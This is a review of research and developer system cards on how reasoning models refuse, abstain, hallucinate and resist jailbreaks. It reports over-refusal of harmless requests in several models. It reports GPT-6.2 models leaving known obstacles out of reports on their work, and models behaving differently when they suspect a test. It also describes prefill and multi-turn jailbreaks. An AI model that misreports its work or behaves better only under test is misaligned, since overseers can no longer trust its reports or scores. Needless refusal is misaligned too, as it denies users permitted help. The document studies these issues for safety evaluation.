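Internal signs of refusal can change during a reasoning model's chain of thought. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's last-layer activations and applied it to every token of the chain of thought. In models with poor safety scores, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high through most of the reasoning. It then dropped sharply, which the researchers call the refusal cliff, at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the chain of thought.

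They interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the probe may have learned to detect harmful subjects instead, because its training examples of refusal all came from harmful prompts and its other examples from ordinary conversations. The models would then recognise the harm throughout but not act on it, like the models in Yong and Bach's study, which recognised harmful requests and still complied with many of them.

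The causal tests don't depend on this interpretation. Yin and colleagues identified a small set of attention heads, the separate units within attention blocks, whose output lowered the refusal score at the cliff. Switching off 3% of these heads could bring the attack success rate below 10%. Cutting the chain of thought short also made the cliff smaller and refusals more common. The models therefore still had a working refusal mechanism, and something in the reasoning reduced its influence on the answer. The altered models may also have refused more harmless requests.

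Reasoning training doesn't always produce the cliff. It appeared in models trained on another model's written reasoning, such as the smaller versions of DeepSeek R1, but Phi-4-Reasoning and the thinking version of Qwen3 showed little or none. The researchers classed those two as RLVR models, but they also differ from the others in their safety data and base models, so the comparison doesn't show that RLVR protects against the cliff. In a further experiment, fine-tuning on only the safety examples with the largest cliffs, less than 2% of the full set, improved safety about as much as fine-tuning on the full set.

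### Whether abstention and refusal share machinery

"I don't know" and "I can't help with that" use similar words, so they may share part of a mechanism. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim et al., 2026) tested this with 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. For example, one prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number, which calls for abstention, and another for a real private individual's, which calls for refusal. Each was paired with a nearly identical prompt that the model should answer. The researchers used three instruction-tuned models and a further-trained version of each, and kept only the sets on which all six models behaved as intended.

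For abstention and refusal separately, the researchers subtracted the average activations on the answerable prompts from the average on the others. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. The paper also reports that 0.92–0.95 of each direction lies along a common direction halfway between them, but this figure follows from the cosine and isn't separate evidence. Two unrelated directions would still score 0.71 on the same measure.

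Probes showed that the overlap is uneven. A probe trained to detect refusals identified abstentions with 80–86% accuracy, while one trained on abstentions identified refusals with 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that refusal relies more on the shared part. A simpler possibility is that the abstention probe learned to detect invented names, since many of its prompts contained them. It could easily do so using Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-entity features, which would help little in spotting a request about a real person.

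The researchers argue that a model first commits to declining and then settles on the reason. Their main evidence is that a direction specific to abstention separates the two cases only in the final layers. But they defined that direction at the last layer and measured raw activations, which tend to grow with depth. Both choices make the separation more likely to appear late. The separation remained concentrated in later layers when they defined the direction elsewhere, but this doesn't correct for the growth in activations. Lindsey and colleagues' circuits suggest the reverse order, in which the model first registers an unfamiliar name or recognises a harm, and this activates a more general response.

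The causal evidence that abstention and refusal share a mechanism is weaker than the correlational evidence. Adding either the abstention or the refusal direction to the activations generally made models decline more of the answerable prompts, including prompts of the other kind. The effect was strong in the further-trained Llama model, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. In a matched example, the component specific to abstention led to wording about missing information, and the component specific to refusal led to wording about safety.

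Son and colleagues suggest that training a model to decline in general may change both behaviours, but they didn't test this directly. When preparing their models, they found that teaching abstention before safety refusals preserved general ability and factual accuracy. The reverse order produced many safety refusals but substantially reduced ability and accuracy.

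## What laboratories report about deployed models

Most of the training experiments and studies of network internals used small or mid-sized models. For the largest commercial models, the main public evidence is the system card, in which the developer outlines a new model's training and reports its safety tests. System cards cover the models people use, after all post-training is complete. But they mostly compare finished models, so they seldom show which stage of training caused a change in behaviour.

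### False claims and abstention

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, from April 2025, attracted attention because it reported that the two new reasoning models made more false claims than the earlier o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. The first two columns of the table below give OpenAI's figures, as reproduced by Willison (2025), and the other two are calculated from them.

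| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither | Wrong share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The last two columns assume that OpenAI's figures are shares of all questions. This seems likely, because shares of attempted answers should add up to about 100%, and OpenAI's figures do not.

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, since smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It reported that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more right and wrong ones, and that explaining this would take more research. This fits the figures, in which o3 answered 29 more of every 100 questions than o1 did, 12 of them correctly and 17 incorrectly. If a right answer earns 1 point, o1 scores higher only when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.7 points.

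A reward for correctness alone could have made o3 less willing to abstain, as it did with the models in Song and colleagues' experiments. But o1 is also a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, and comparing the two can't show which difference in their training mattered. PersonQA is OpenAI's own test, and Willison could find no further details about it.

The same card shows almost no change in resistance to jailbreaks. On human-written jailbreaks, the share of replies that were not unsafe was 100% for o3, 99% for o4-mini and 97% for o1. On StrongReject, an academic test of common attacks, the models scored 97%, 96% and 97%, in the same order. The hallucination rate doubled between o1 and o3 while these scores changed little, so a developer can't infer one fault from the other.

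OpenAI reported a change in the opposite direction in the SimpleQA comparison it published with the September 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini and made about a third as many errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card lists GPT-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini, so the comparison is between two generations of the same product.

The newer model also abstained selectively. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 99 and got 24 right. If it had answered a random 48 of them, it would have got about 12 right. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 48 and got 22 right, so it probably abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, says that expressing uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. The comparison doesn't show which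 part of training taught the model to abstain this way.

### Safe completions

In 2025 OpenAI also changed how it trains models to handle risky requests. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. This works poorly for dual-use requests, whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. For example, a worried parent and someone planning an attack might use the same words to ask which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed.

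*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that judges the model's answer instead of the user's presumed intent. In SFT, the model learns to reason about the text of the safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity. It also rewards answers that help the user, either directly by doing what the user asked or indirectly, for example by offering a safe alternative.

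A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the incentives differ. One reward is helpfulness minus severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other gives 1 point for refusing any request labelled harmful.

| Reply to the question about toxic gas | Helpfulness | Severity | Safe-completion reward | Refusal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact amounts for making the gas | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
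| Which products to keep apart, and why | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Refusal with a poison helpline number | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Refusal only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the refusal rule, the useful safety advice scores no better than the dangerous recipe. Under the other reward, the safety advice scores highest and a flat refusal scores zero. This ranking depends on the size of the penalty. If the recipe's severity were only 0.2, the recipe would score 0.8 and outrank the safety advice.

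OpenAI compared safe-completion models with refusal-trained models in controlled experiments, and compared GPT-5 with o3, which had ordinary refusal training. The safe-completion models were safer on dual-use prompts and much more helpful, and their remaining failures were less severe. Human and automated evaluations both favoured them.

The controlled experiments are better evidence than the comparison between products, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in much more than its safety training. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had also reduced hallucinations and sycophancy and improved instruction-following. Still, the method changes both SFT and the reward, so the controlled experiments can show that it works but not how much each stage contributes.

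Safe completions also make some common measures less useful. A test that treats every non-refusal as a successful attack would fail a model for giving the safety advice in the table. Scoring whether the reply is unsafe, as the o3 card does, avoids this problem.

### The GPT-6 models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, credits "new robustness safety training techniques" with making the model much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, on a set of jailbreaks asking for forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

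A model can achieve such a result by refusing more of everything. OpenAI reports that Astra instead gave safer responses to unsafe requests and refused fewer harmless ones, in tests using difficult requests from real use and from people trying to make the model misbehave. If both improvements hold, the new training did more than change how readily the model refuses. But the safety overview describes changes to Astra that range from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading of its answers in reinforcement learning. OpenAI may well be right to credit the new techniques, since it can run comparisons that it doesn't publish, but the difference between Astra and Sol doesn't establish that those techniques caused the improvement.

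OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. The same weights can therefore give two over-refusal rates, and a test from an ordinary account would measure only the rate for users who aren't flagged.

In October, OpenAI released two more models and reported their results in a card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). A Chinese news report on GPT-6's resistance to jailbreaks (Bao, 2026) gives several of the card's figures. On prompts involving severe biological or chemical threats, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.980 for safe refusal, compared with 0.954 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On dual-use prompts, the scores were 0.971 and 0.945. Both new models also resisted jailbreaks spread over several turns better than GPT-5.6 Sol, however large the attacker's budget.

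OpenAI updated the safety training data for cyberattacks, biological threats and violence. The biological safety scores rose, but the cybersecurity ones were about the same as GPT-5.6's. New data on a subject evidently doesn't guarantee a higher score, though the new cybersecurity data may have prevented a drop that other changes would have caused.

On November 17, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its next release. Citing the card, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse during development and responded by adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz describes the problem as only partly mitigated. The cause might be further training on other tasks, which can also make small open models lose refusals, or a change in the safety training itself.

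The 2026 cards are harder to use as evidence about hallucination. The hallucination sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the October card report performance on cases that users had flagged. These cases reflect real use better than PersonQA does, but choosing them this way can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each give false answers to 10% of questions, though not always the same questions. If the test contains only cases where users caught the old model in an error, the old model is wrong on all of them, and the new one will look much better even though it's no more accurate overall.

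Agents can also mislead users without getting any fact about the world wrong. The GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A user who reads that a task is finished may then believe something false, and trivia questions would not detect this problem.

### Anthropic's recent models

Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 compares it with Sonnet 4.6. In tests of cybersecurity requests inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 hallucinated much less.

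Sonnet 5 was also generally more robust to misuse, but slightly more susceptible to prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. Qi and colleagues would expect this weakness from shallow safety training, so the two results don't conflict.

Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, had nearly the opposite pattern. It rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In multi-turn conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5. Adding the safety instructions from the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, improved its responses. Because these instructions don't change the model's weights, tests without them better measure the effect of training, though tests with them are closer to what claude.ai users see.

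The newest versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the card's account of how Anthropic trained them, so the card describes no new training method that could explain an improvement.

He also quotes a finding about overconfidence from an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. The model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", overestimating how original small variations on existing work were, and it cited literature with little relevance to the problem. Standard calibration tests would miss its errors about originality because they require questions with known answers, and there is no known answer to how original a research idea is.

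The two companies use different tests, so none of these results can show whose models hallucinate less or resist jailbreaks better.

### Filters outside the model

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. Fable could therefore block a biologist's request that Mythos would answer, and post-training would not explain the difference.

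*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how these safeguards worked in Fable 5, an earlier version. Separate classifiers checked whether prompts involved cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. Flagged prompts did not go to Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. In Claude Code, only a separate log entry recorded the switch, so an evaluator who didn't check the logs could credit Fable 5 with another model's answers. Developers who used the programming interface got a refusal by default, which an evaluator running a simple over-refusal test would attribute to Fable 5.

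Adjusting such a filter can greatly change users' experience. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A biologist who used the model in July and again in September might conclude that Anthropic had retrained it to refuse less, when it had adjusted the filter.

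Filters can also hide a weakness in the model. In a simple case where the model and the filter fail independently, the chance that a harmful request gets through is

$$P(\text{through}) = (1 - r)(1 - f)$$

where $r$ is the share of harmful requests the model refuses and $f$ is the share the filter catches. With a filter that catches 99%, a model that refuses 95% lets through 0.05% of harmful requests, and one that refuses only 10% lets through 0.9%. A test of 50 harmful requests would probably find no failures in either product.

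The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. One test asked for help with evading biosecurity screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused. But when OpenAI turned off the external biology classifiers, an early version rarely refused, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reported this on October 30, and OpenAI later supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test.

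This design is the most informative of these reports because it separates the model's own refusals from the filter's, but it doesn't show the cause. SecureBio describes the versions as sharing an underlying checkpoint, so OpenAI may have fixed the problem without retraining the model.

### Changes in training and testing between releases

Developers disclose little about how they train deployed models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores OpenAI 0 on disclosing how it acquired the data for o3 and o4-mini. The company listed only broad sources, such as public web pages, partners, users and human trainers. *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. Outside researchers therefore can't check whether a model had already learned the facts in its SFT answers, or what share of its safety data were refusals, though both affected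 behaviour in experiments on open models.

The tests also change between system cards. For the *GPT-5.2* system card, OpenAI removed StrongReject prompts that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely, because most scores were already near the maximum. This makes differences between models easier to see, but the new scores can't be compared directly with those in earlier cards. For example, a model that fails on 30 of 1,000 prompts scores 97%. If the tester removes 800 prompts that no model fails, the same 30 failures give a score of 85%.

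On the filtered test, GPT-5.2-thinking did better than GPT-5.1-thinking, but GPT-5.2-instant did worse than GPT-5.1-instant. OpenAI investigated the decline and traced some of the errors to the automatic grader rather than the model. Grading errors could also affect reported improvements, which developers have less reason to investigate.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. According to Bao, OpenAI warned that test awareness affected some of its October results, because models sometimes mistook an obstacle built into a test for an attempt to manipulate them. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its refusal and jailbreak scores may overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

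Developers could answer many of these questions by running the same tests on their own checkpoints before and after each post-training stage, with filters off. OpenAI published a similar comparison in 2023, showing GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training.
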